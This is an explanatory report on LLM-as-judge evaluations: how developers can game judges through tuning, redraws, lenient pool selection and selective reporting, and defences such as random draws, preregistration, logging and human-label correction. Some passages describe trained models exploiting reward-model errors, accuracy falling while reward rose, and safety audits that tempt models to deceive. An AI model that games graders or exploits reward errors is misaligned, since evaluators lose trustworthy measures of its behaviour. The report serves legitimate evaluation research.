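| 3 | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 73% |

In the held-out judge test, Larch's revised chatbot gained 10 points with judge B and 4 with judge A. If other judges responded as A did, drawing one judge at random from five, including B, would reduce Larch's expected gain from 10 points to 5.2, and no pool could reduce it below 4. Some of those 4 points are a real improvement, which the evaluator wants to reward.

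Rotation and panels give the same expected gain as a draw, because the judge that Larch prepared for still supplies 1/K of the scores. A panel that takes the median instead of the mean can give a larger gain. When Larch added headings to please judge B, the three scores went from 70, 74 and 81 to 70, 82 and 81. The mean rose by 2.7 points, but the median rose by 7, from 74 to 81. Extra points from the most lenient judge don't change the median, but it can rise by most of what a developer gains with the middle judge.

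Measured values of t can be high. The legal prompts that Elganayni and colleagues tuned to their strict judge gained 4.22 points with it and 3.07 with the lenient one, so t was 0.73. A random draw between the two judges would have reduced the expected gain only to 3.65. For the prompts tuned to the lenient judge, t was 1.16, and a draw would have increased the expected gain from 5.73 to 6.19. The strict judge's wider range of scores may partly explain the higher t.

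The formula also assumes that the developer tunes to only one judge. A developer who knows the pool can tune to its average, and Zhou's maths experiment showed that this can produce wrong answers that fool other judges too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on school maths with rewards from a group of evaluators. The reward was less erratic than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

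An evaluator with only one judge model can still vary the prompt. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents that use software tools, draws the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the agent can't fit its answers to one wording. This takes little extra work, but t is probably close to 1 between two prompts for the same model, because the model's stylistic bias stays the same.

### Redraws, withdrawals and resubmissions

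A random draw loses much of its value if a developer can reject the result. Suppose judges' offsets are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a developer that has seen its first score may replace it with a score from a new random judge. A new draw is worth 0 on average, so the developer should keep a positive offset and replace a negative one. Half the time it keeps an offset that averages 0.5, and half the time it gets a new one that averages 0. The right to redraw is therefore worth

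½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25

If the pool ran from 6 points below average to 6 points above it, one redraw would be worth 1.5 points. Other rules have other values:

| What the developer may do after seeing its first score | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Ask for a second score, with the average of the two counting | 0.125 |
| Replace the first score once | 0.25 |
| Ask for a second score and keep the better one | 0.33 |
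| Replace the score up to ten times | 0.74 |

Averaging the two scores still rewards a developer that asks for a redraw only when the first score was low. The gain disappears if the developer must decide whether to ask before it knows the judge or the score. It also nearly disappears if each question gets a separate draw, because the judges' offsets average out. Over 300 questions, the gain from a redraw is about 0.013 instead of 0.25.

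Three rules follow for tests with one draw per submission:

1. A developer may withdraw freely until it learns its judge or its score. After that, the result stands.
2. An unchanged candidate keeps its judge. If a technical fault spoils the run, the same judge repeats it. If that judge is no longer available, the next one takes over, in an order that the evaluator drew at the start.
3. A changed candidate gets a new judge, who scores both the old version and the new one. The evaluator adds the difference to the old score.

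The third rule prevents developers from tuning a candidate to a judge it has already drawn, or using a trivial edit to get a fresh score from a different judge. Suppose Larch drew judge A, scored 70, revised its chatbot and then drew judge C, which gives the old version 81 and the new one 84. Larch's new score is 73, the original 70 plus the 3 points gained from the revision, because the change of judge should not affect the score.

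With a separate draw for each question, the evaluator can simply test the new version with a fresh schedule.

### Choosing suitable judges without making them predictable

A uniform draw ignores that some judges suit some questions better than others. Academic conferences have the same problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Most use software that scores how closely each reviewer's past work and stated interests match each paper, then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Reviewers can misstate their interests to help a friend's paper or hurt a rival's. Investigators at one computer science conference found a group of authors and reviewers doing this to help one another.

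*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. The algorithm first finds the probabilities that maximize the expected similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers, within the caps and the reviewers' workload limits. It then draws an assignment with those probabilities. On data from a large machine-learning conference in 2018, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. Under that cap, a reviewer who manipulated the system would have at most a 50% chance of getting the paper they wanted.

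The method is easier to apply to AI judges, because they have no workload limits. If each judge's chance of selection is capped at 50%, the two most suitable judges each get a question half the time. If the cap is one third, the three most suitable each get it a third of the time. A developer that prepares for a judge with selection probability q has an expected gain of g × (q + (1 − q) × t), where g is the gain under that judge and t is the fraction of it that carries over to other judges. With t at 0.4, a 50% cap leaves 70% of the gain, compared with 52% for a uniform draw from five judges. The evaluator has to decide whether the better-qualified judges are worth that difference.

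Jecmen and colleagues also limit the chance that two connected reviewers, such as two from the same university, get the same paper. An evaluator could similarly keep two judges from one developer off the same panel. Because reviewers are assigned at random, a conference can publish its similarity scores and software without revealing who reviewed what. An evaluator can likewise publish the pool, the caps and the code, as long as the seed stays secret until the answers have been submitted.

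### When uncertainty deters gaming

A random draw dilutes the gain from tuning, and it might also change what a developer chooses to do. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that people preparing for a civil service exam would study the whole subject if they couldn't find out which parts it would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

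In one economic model, an employer wants a worker to balance two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer announces how much it will pay for each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Under an opaque scheme, the employer has two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will put some effort into both tasks as insurance.

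Suppose Larch has a week to improve its chatbot, and the evaluator will draw one of two judges. The first rewards only accurate citations, and the second only clear wording. Spending the week on citations would raise the first judge's score by 12 points, and spending it on wording would raise the second's by 10.

| How Larch spends the week | Gain with the first judge | Gain with the second | Average |
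|---|---|---|---|
| All on citations | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Half on each | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A company that cares only about its average score spends the whole week on citations, just as it would with a single known judge that gives citations and wording equal weight. A company that can't risk a gain of zero splits the week between citations and wording, as the evaluator wanted.

Opacity costs the employer money because workers want more pay for bearing more risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better for the employer if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker's aversion to risk is low enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the two tasks. Opacity can be better if the worker strongly dislikes risk, finds the two tasks almost equally easy, and works for an employer who needs both done. These are mathematical results, and it is unknown whether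 AI developers behave this way.

The theory also conflicts with the advice to draw a judge for each question. Over hundreds of questions, Larch would gain almost exactly 6 points from working on citations alone or 5.5 from splitting its time. With so little risk, it has no reason to split its time. An evaluator who wants balance could instead average each judge's scores separately, correct for leniency, and use the lower average. Citations alone would then earn nothing and the split would earn 5 points, with no random draw needed, but one eccentric judge could decide the result.

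### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of nine sounds far more reliable than a single judge, but the members often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the average of K judges is only as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

| Judges on the panel | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
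| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The middle column uses the correlation among Kohli's nine judges. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five of them would have done almost as well. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

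Kohli's standard was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be questions that people disagreed on. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.7. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, although identifying that judge requires known answers.

Choosing judges from different companies is not a reliable solution. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 and found an average correlation of 0.56, which means the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate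 models and among models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models built for making decisions and found that both tended to misjudge the same answers.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A higher effective number therefore means that a panel holds more independent information, but not necessarily that it is right more often.

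Correlated errors can also make a small difference between two candidates look certain. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, and an evaluator might test for significance as if all 1,000 were independent. Hossain and colleagues compared this test with one that counts each pair of answers once. In one category of questions, the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while the test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. Evaluators should count each pair once, however many judges they have.

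Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, suggest building a panel one judge at a time. Using a small set of labelled examples, they add a judge only if it improves on the judges already chosen, and they call on some judges only for the kinds of question where they help. On a test of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions, this method was right 73% of the time with three or four judges per question, compared with 67% for all seven judges together and 68% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the method stopped at one judge. However, sending certain questions to a specialist makes the judge predictable again, so an evaluator who expects gaming should cap the probability that each specialist is chosen.

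### Choosing the pool

Someone still has to choose the pool of judges, whether an evaluation uses random draws, rotation or panels. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of four judges, each from a different model family, to panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Switching panels changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the four-family panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use measurements like theirs to build a panel that favours one family.

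The best-of-K calculation can be extended to show what choosing the pool is worth. Suppose judges' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a developer picks the most favourable judges for its pool:

| Judges available | Judges picked for the pool | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.16s |
| 5 | 3 | 0.55s |
| 10 | 5 | 0.74s |
| 20 | 5 | 1.21s |

Choosing the five most lenient judges from 20 raises a developer's score more, on average, than choosing the single most lenient from five. A developer could therefore announce a panel of five judges from five companies, draw among them fairly, and still gain more than a rival that openly chose the most lenient of five.

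Family preference is another reason to check which judges are in the pool. If a judge gives its own family's candidate L points more than unrelated judges do, and that family holds one of K places in the pool, the candidate's average score rises by L/K. With Awuni and colleagues' average lift of 6.7 points, holding one place in four raises the candidate's average by 1.7 points, and holding two raises it by 3.4.

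The following rules cover the pool and the seed:

1. Someone with no stake in the result sets the pool, before any judge has scored the candidates.
2. They choose by a rule that others can check, such as the newest available model from each developer whose judge reaches a stated accuracy on labelled examples. A list of names with no stated rule could be the result of shopping.
3. No developer has more than one judge in the pool. If enough good judges remain, the evaluator leaves out every developer that has a candidate in the comparison. Otherwise each of those developers gets one judge. Removing only a candidate's own relative would give each candidate a different pool, and so a different level of leniency.
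4. Nobody can choose the seed or try several. An evaluator who generates seeds privately can keep going until one gives a convenient schedule.
5. The draw takes place after the developers have handed in their answers.

One way to satisfy the fourth rule is to name a future public event, such as the winning numbers of a particular state lottery, and use its result as the seed. Another is to let the parties produce the seed together. Suppose a customer and Larch need to draw one of five judges, numbered 0 to 4. Each seals a whole number from 0 to 4 in an envelope. They open both envelopes, add the numbers and divide by 5, and the remainder is the judge's number. If they wrote 4 and 3, the sum is 7 and they get judge 2. As long as one of them picked at random and neither saw the other's number, all five judges are equally likely. A party that refuses to open its envelope has to forfeit, because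 otherwise it could look at the other number first and back out of a bad draw.

### Bias that the whole pool shares

No method of assigning judges can remove a bias that all the judges share. In Zhu and colleagues' formulas, v_j measures only how far the judges are from one another. If all five judges score long answers one point too high, the panel average for those answers is also one point too high, and rotation produces the same error.

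In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 AI judges two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an apology for being unable to help, and asked which was safer. The judges should have declared a tie, but nine clearly preferred the apologetic copy, one was nearly neutral and one preferred the other copy. Averaged over all 11, the apologetic copy won 46 percentage points more often than it lost. Drawing a judge at random from this pool, or rotating through it, would therefore favour apologies by the same 46 points on average.

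The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers then raised its win rate by an average of 6.5 points. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Juries chosen for their resistance to such tricks did better than single judges, but the tricks still affected them.

Reward models show the same pattern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging several reward models reduced overoptimisation. Averaging worked better when the reward models had separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage. But in both cases, the models being trained still exploited errors that all the reward models shared.

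The amount of disagreement among the judges does not reveal a bias they all share. Such a bias is more dangerous when a developer generates many answers and submits the one the panel rates highest. Afrin and Shihab calculate an upper limit on how much this selection can inflate the score. The limit grows slowly with the number of answers, and is 1.7 times as high for 1,000 answers as for ten.

A simple rule can prevent some errors that judges share, if the evaluator already knows about them. AgentTune, for example, caps a judge's score at 0.2 out of 1 when an answer shares no words with the documents it should be based on.

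To detect judging errors nobody has thought of, the evaluator needs answers scored by people or checked against known facts. If the panel gives a random sample of Larch's answers 75 on average and careful human graders give the same answers 69, the panel overrates Larch by about 6 points, which the evaluator can subtract from Larch's score. Each candidate needs its own sample, because a pool of judges that overrates apologies or long answers will overrate some candidates more than others.

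## Fixing the judge in advance and reporting every result

A developer whose judges come from a fair draw can still try several prompts and publish only the best score. Scientists guard against this kind of selection with preregistration, filing a dated plan of a study before collecting the data. This works in a drug trial because the results don't exist yet when the plan is filed. But anyone can run a released AI judge before filing a plan. Larch could try six judge configurations on Monday, find that one gives a score of 84, and on Tuesday register a plan to use only that one. It would then follow its plan exactly, and the registration would make the selected score look more trustworthy.

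### Registering a judge that nobody can try yet

Thomas and colleagues address this problem by having researchers commit to a model that has not come out yet. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Settle the whole procedure on current models, including the data, the prompt, the settings and the treatment of unreadable outputs.
2. Name the future models that will be eligible.
3. File the plan with a registry that dates it.
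4. Run the plan on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The second step needs the most care, because an outsider must be able to tell whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid outputs. The plan should also cover what happens if a new family appears or a model falls outside the limits.

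The protocol was tested on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day has fewer calories in about half the pairs. A configuration gave a false result if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

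Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models. Whenever a configuration gave a false result, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The last column comes from a count of all the valid results they published:

| Task | False results | Failed to carry over | Carried over | False results among all valid results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 26.1% | 12% |
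| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 27.3% | 24% |

In the diary task, a configuration that had given a false result on one model was hardly more likely than any other to give one on the next. Many of these results may have been luck, since a fair coin tossed 100 times has a 31% chance of landing heads at least 53 times. In the review task, a configuration that had given one false result was about twice as likely as average to give another. A prompt that exploits a bias common to many models could repeat its false result even more often.

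The protocol also worked fairly well when someone trying to cheat chose which configuration to register. At least 60% of false results failed to carry over, whether the cheater registered the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far.

Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them did not on Grok. But four configurations that had been harmless on GPT-5.4 gave false results on Grok. A researcher who had waited for the new model without committing to a plan could have reported one of those four.

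The protocol did not seem to make real effects harder to detect. When Thomas and colleagues built true differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test with the same model did.

### What can still go wrong

About a quarter of the false results survived. Someone can raise that rate by secretly registering several plans and revealing only the successful one. If each plan independently has a 27% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 79% of the time. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after a delay.

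The list of eligible models can also favour one side. Even when the list was limited to one provider, at least half of the false results failed to carry over, although some of these figures rest on very few cases. Judging adds another risk, because Larch could list only models from the family its chatbot is built on, expecting them to favour output from their own family. A company that makes judge models may also have tried its next release internally. The list should therefore cover several developers and leave out any with a stake in the result.

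The median wait for a new model was about 10 days, and the mean was 14.5 days. A shorter list would make the wait longer. Nobody knows in advance how lenient the new judge will be, so the plan should set any pass mark relative to a reference model.

### Publishing every run

Under the full disclosure that *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends, Larch would publish all six of its configurations. The table adds invented scores for the second of its two rivals:

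| Judge | Prompt | Larch | Rival | Larch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| A | Second | 68 | 74 | −6 |
| B | First | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| B | Second | 77 | 81 | −4 |
| C | First | 81 | 80 | +1 |
| C | Second | 84 | 82 | +2 |
| Average | | 75.7 | 78.5 | −2.8 |

If Larch published only the last configuration, it would appear to beat its rival and clear a pass mark of 78. The full table shows that it does neither without judge C. If Larch had registered judge B with the first prompt, its main result would be 74, and the other rows would show how much that score depends on the configuration.

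Each score should be an average over several runs, because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same answer even at its least random setting. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same answers. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes mostly averaged out, and its leading group of models stayed the same in all ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three models differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari recommends using at least five runs and judges from at least two families, and publishing the scores from every run so that readers can calculate their own margins of error.

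### A log that the developer can't edit

Larch could delete the four rows that hurt it, and nobody else would know. Disclosure therefore needs a record that the reporting party can't change.

A cryptographic commitment can help show that the judge was fixed in advance. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment reveals nothing about its content, and nobody can later open it to show different content. Evaluators often publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator can publish the hash of a judge's prompt before the test and the prompt itself afterwards.

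*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) sealed the judge settings, the sample and the order of submission in this way before making almost 130,000 requests to judges. The paper calls this self-registration because no outside registry held the plan. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) went further and had each run's log record the exact version of the code and rules behind it. In one series, Bronder committed the rules 18 seconds before the run started. Faking that order would mean fabricating hours of logs, but Bronder controlled both the rules and the logs. Bronder plans to add an outside registry and timestamps.

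A hash shows that a plan hasn't changed, but not that it was the only plan. Larch could hash six plans and reveal only one. The customer can prevent this in the official test by sending every judge request through its own account. The customer then holds the log, and the provider's bill gives a second count of the requests. The log should include failed and interrupted runs. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) used a counter that registered each request before it was sent, so retries and failures also counted. The log can't detect private trials run from another account, so committing to an unreleased judge adds protection.

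Other proposals would let outsiders check more. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes putting sealed results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the reporting company doesn't control. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a public agency that must keep its judging method secret so that applicants can't game it. Secure hardware could prove that the agency used the model it declared. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety tests and notes that users must trust the hardware's maker. Such hardware can prove which judge ran, but not that the judge was a good choice or that nobody tried others first.

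### Pinning a judge and replacing it

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so evaluators "pin" the judge by requesting one exact version. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the software checked the version identifier after every request and stopped if the identifier didn't match the plan.

Pinning does not make the judge fully repeatable, as Ayyagari's reruns show. Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten candidates and sent identical requests the next day. Every recorded identifier was unchanged, but the rankings agreed at a rate of 0.78, below the 0.99 their plan required. This was an unusually hard test because the candidates were almost equal in quality. Agreement was about as low within a single day, so the passage of time was probably not the cause.

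A provider can also withdraw a pinned judge, as happened with one Ayyagari had planned to use. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping their own copy of an open-weight judge, but if they use any judge for long, developers have time to tune their models to it. Replacing the judge reduces that problem but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of AI judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. The two GPT versions put 33% of the proposals on different sides of a threshold. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different, specific justification for each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes tested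 on student essays shifted the judge's severity, but in no consistent direction.

Zhang and Yang propose about 200 trial calls before a new judge scores anything that matters. Both versions score a fixed set of sound and flawed examples, and the evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell the examples apart? If more than half of its scores are identical, or it barely separates sound work from flawed, don't use it.
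2. Has it reordered the examples more than a rerun of either version would? If so, rescore every old candidate or keep the old judge.
3. Has it only become stricter or more lenient? If so, adjust its scores.

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the procedure then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of judges. The examples should not include the candidate's answers. Otherwise a developer could reject each new judge until it found a favourable one, and cite the test as the reason.

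An evaluator can both pin a judge and register for the next model, using the old pinned judge to compare new results with earlier ones and the next model, once released, to confirm the main claim. The plan should state which result counts if the two judges disagree.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Human labels can remove much of the benefit of choosing a lenient judge. Suppose judge C gives Larch's answers an average of 81 and judge A gives them 70. People score a random sample of 100 answers and give them an average of 69. On that sample, C's average is 80.5 and A's is 70.5, so C scores 11.5 points higher than people do and A scores 1.5 points higher. Subtracting these errors from the full averages gives 69.5 for C and 68.5 for A, which reduces the gap between the judges from 11 points to 1.

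For pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard correction is

true share of good answers = (pass rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of good answers that the judge passes and f is the share of bad answers that it passes, both estimated from the human labels. If a strict judge has h = 95% and f = 20% and passes 74% of all answers, the corrected share of good answers is (74 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 72%. A lenient judge with h = 98% and f = 50% would pass about 85% of the same answers, and the correction again gives 72%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this approach can be more precise than human labels alone, because the judge can score many more answers. But *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that mistakes in the human labels carry over into the estimates of h and f.

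The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges and found that, on rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. Such a judge can still give one chatbot a small, consistent bonus, which easily looks like a significant difference when there is little other noise in the scores.

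Correcting for errors in a model's labels can reduce false positives but miss more real effects, a tradeoff that Baumann and colleagues measured in *Large Language Model Hacking*. Analyses that used uncorrected model labels gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time. Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut this to about 10%. Two methods that combined human and model labels and corrected for the model's errors also reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%. But these methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected combinations. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%. An evaluator who mainly fears approving a bad chatbot should accept more missed improvements than one who is looking for promising ideas to test further.

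Arawjo is more optimistic about combining the two kinds of label. If people label n of N answers, and ρ is the correlation between their scores and the judge's, the combination is worth about this many human labels:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

If humans label 100 of 1,000 answers, combining their labels with the judge's scores is equivalent to having 122 human labels when ρ² is 0.2, 156 when it is 0.4, and 357 when it is 0.8. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The two studies used different methods and data, but one likely reason they disagree is that a correction helps only if the judge's scores correlate well with human opinion on the task.

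Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each candidate, on randomly chosen answers that were not used to tune the judge. The evaluator should also register the correction method, because trying several methods and keeping the best result is another form of selective reporting.

### Testing a judge before committing to it

An evaluator can test a judge by changing answers in ways that should or should not affect the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this. The software rewrites a good answer to break the rules, which should change the verdict. It also rewords answers, alters their spacing, makes them longer or shorter without changing the content, and submits exact copies, none of which should affect it.

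One study tested four judges on each of four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. One benchmark used records of AI agents at work, which software had edited either to break the rules or to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 records that broke the rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14. Of the 16 that followed the rules, Opus judged 15 correctly and Gemini 12. Sixteen records of each kind are too few to rank the judges, but the results show why an evaluator should measure both missed violations and false alarms. Changes to spacing generally caused more trouble than rewording.

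The evaluator should run a small pilot before setting the thresholds a judge must meet. Zhu and Zhang set their thresholds without first running one, and their study ended without testing its main hypothesis because the judges could not meet them. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's requests would have revealed the problem. For questions with definite answers, the pilot can include Gozel's test of whether the judge solves the tasks itself.

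Nobody can test an unreleased judge, but the plan can specify the tests and the results the judge must achieve before it is given the candidate's answers.

### A specimen commitment

A customer who wants to compare Larch's chatbot with a rival could register the following plan. The numbers here are examples, and the real ones should come from a pilot.

1. Larch claims that its chatbot will score higher than the rival on the customer's 300 tax questions. Any other finding from this test is exploratory.
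2. The customer collects both chatbots' answers on the day of registration and publishes a hash of them.
3. The judge will be the first general-purpose model released after that day by one of the four developers named in the attached list. None of them supplies a model to Larch or the rival.
4. The judge must first score the attached reference answers. It fails if more than half of its scores are identical, if it separates sound from flawed answers by less than 0.30 standard deviations, or if more than 2% of its outputs are unreadable. The next eligible model then replaces it. If none passes within 60 days, the customer draws a judge at random from the attached pool of tested models.
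5. The judge scores every answer five times from 0 to 100, using the attached prompt and settings, without seeing the chatbots' names.
6. Two tax specialists appointed by the customer score both chatbots' answers to 100 randomly drawn questions, also without names. The main result is Larch's average lead after the attached correction, with a 95% confidence interval. The claim succeeds only if the whole interval is above zero.
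7. All requests to judges go through the customer's account. The customer publishes every run, including failed and interrupted ones, with the exact model version and the uncorrected scores.
8. Anyone who changes this plan must publish the change, its date and the reason. The customer also reports the result under the original plan wherever possible.

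## Who picks the graders when AI companies test their own models

In the specimen plan, the customer appoints the judge and holds the log. An AI company that tests its own model before release can do both itself. Outsiders learn which judge it chose mainly from its system card or model card, a report released with the model that describes how the company tested it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* the same month. Both companies have released newer models since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* dates from February 2026, so it is a weaker guide to current practice.

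### Which model did the grading

The table covers tests in which a grader has to interpret an answer. The last column lists any further checks the company describes alongside the result.

| Test | Grader | Same family as the tested model? | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: behavioural audit | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | None |
| Anthropic: political even-handedness | A Claude model, version not given | Yes | None |
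| Anthropic: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Claude Opus 5 looks for copied answers |
| Anthropic: DRACO (research reports) | Claude Opus 4.6, replacing Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Five runs of the same grader |
| Anthropic: GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | Claude Opus 4.7, replacing Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | None |
| Anthropic: HealthBench (medical conversations) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | None |
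| OpenAI: replies to harmful requests | Not named | Unknown | None |
| Google: internal safety evaluations | Automated, not named | Unknown | Scores exclude human evaluation |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how often the grader for its results in the table agreed with a person or with a second judge. Anthropic's policy experts read conversations from its tests of harmful requests, but they described their findings in words, without giving an agreement rate.

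OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test questions change, so readers shouldn't compare new scores with those in earlier system cards. It therefore reports fresh scores for some older models alongside those for new models. It also applies the idea of a held-out judge to attackers, by taking half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

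Many capability results don't depend on a judge. In ProgramBench, for example, a model must rebuild a piece of software, and more than 247,000 automatic tests check whether the copy behaves like the original.

### What a grader from the same family can distort

The behavioural audit is Anthropic's broadest test of how a model behaves. An investigator model puts the tested model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, some of which tempt it to deceive a user or help with a crime. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen dimensions. Claude Mythos 5 was the judge, and it shared the investigator's role with a variant of itself trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards.

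Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare Claude models with one another, so any extra points the judge gives all Claude models equally cancel out. Those points would still distort a comparison with another company's model or a fixed pass mark.

Mythos 5 also judged its own sessions, and it gave itself a worse overall score for misaligned behaviour than it gave Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. It may still have favoured itself a little, though not enough to come first. Detecting such a bias would require scores from other judges.

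Anthropic did test for one kind of favouritism. It gave models transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 graded the transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. But the test measures only the effect of the label, so it can't detect a preference for familiar writing.

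Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic generally takes other developers' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so two models in one chart may have had different graders. For DRACO, a benchmark made by the search company Perplexity, Anthropic tells readers not to compare its own scores directly with the original ones. Perplexity had found that changing the judge could move a score by 10 to 25 points.

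The choice of measure can affect a score even more than the choice of grader. On GDP.pdf, Anthropic reports the average share of criteria that an answer meets. A strict measure would count only answers that meet every criterion. Anthropic reports both measures for a legal benchmark, on which Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but fully completed only 19.1% of the tasks. A reader comparing two companies' scores should therefore check the measure before the grader.

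### What happens when researchers change the judge

Changing the judge did not change the ranking of the systems in DRACO or of the shopping assistants in *ShoppingComp*. Similar evidence exists for Petri, an open safety-auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model questions a target and another scores the conversation, on 38 dimensions by default.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) ran Petri 2.0 on the same scenarios with different auditors and judges. The targets included ordinary models and versions altered to stop refusing harmful requests. On the "concerning" dimension, most of the variation in scores came from the target and little from the auditor or judge. With reliable pairs of auditor and judge, altered models scored higher than ordinary ones in over 99% of comparisons.

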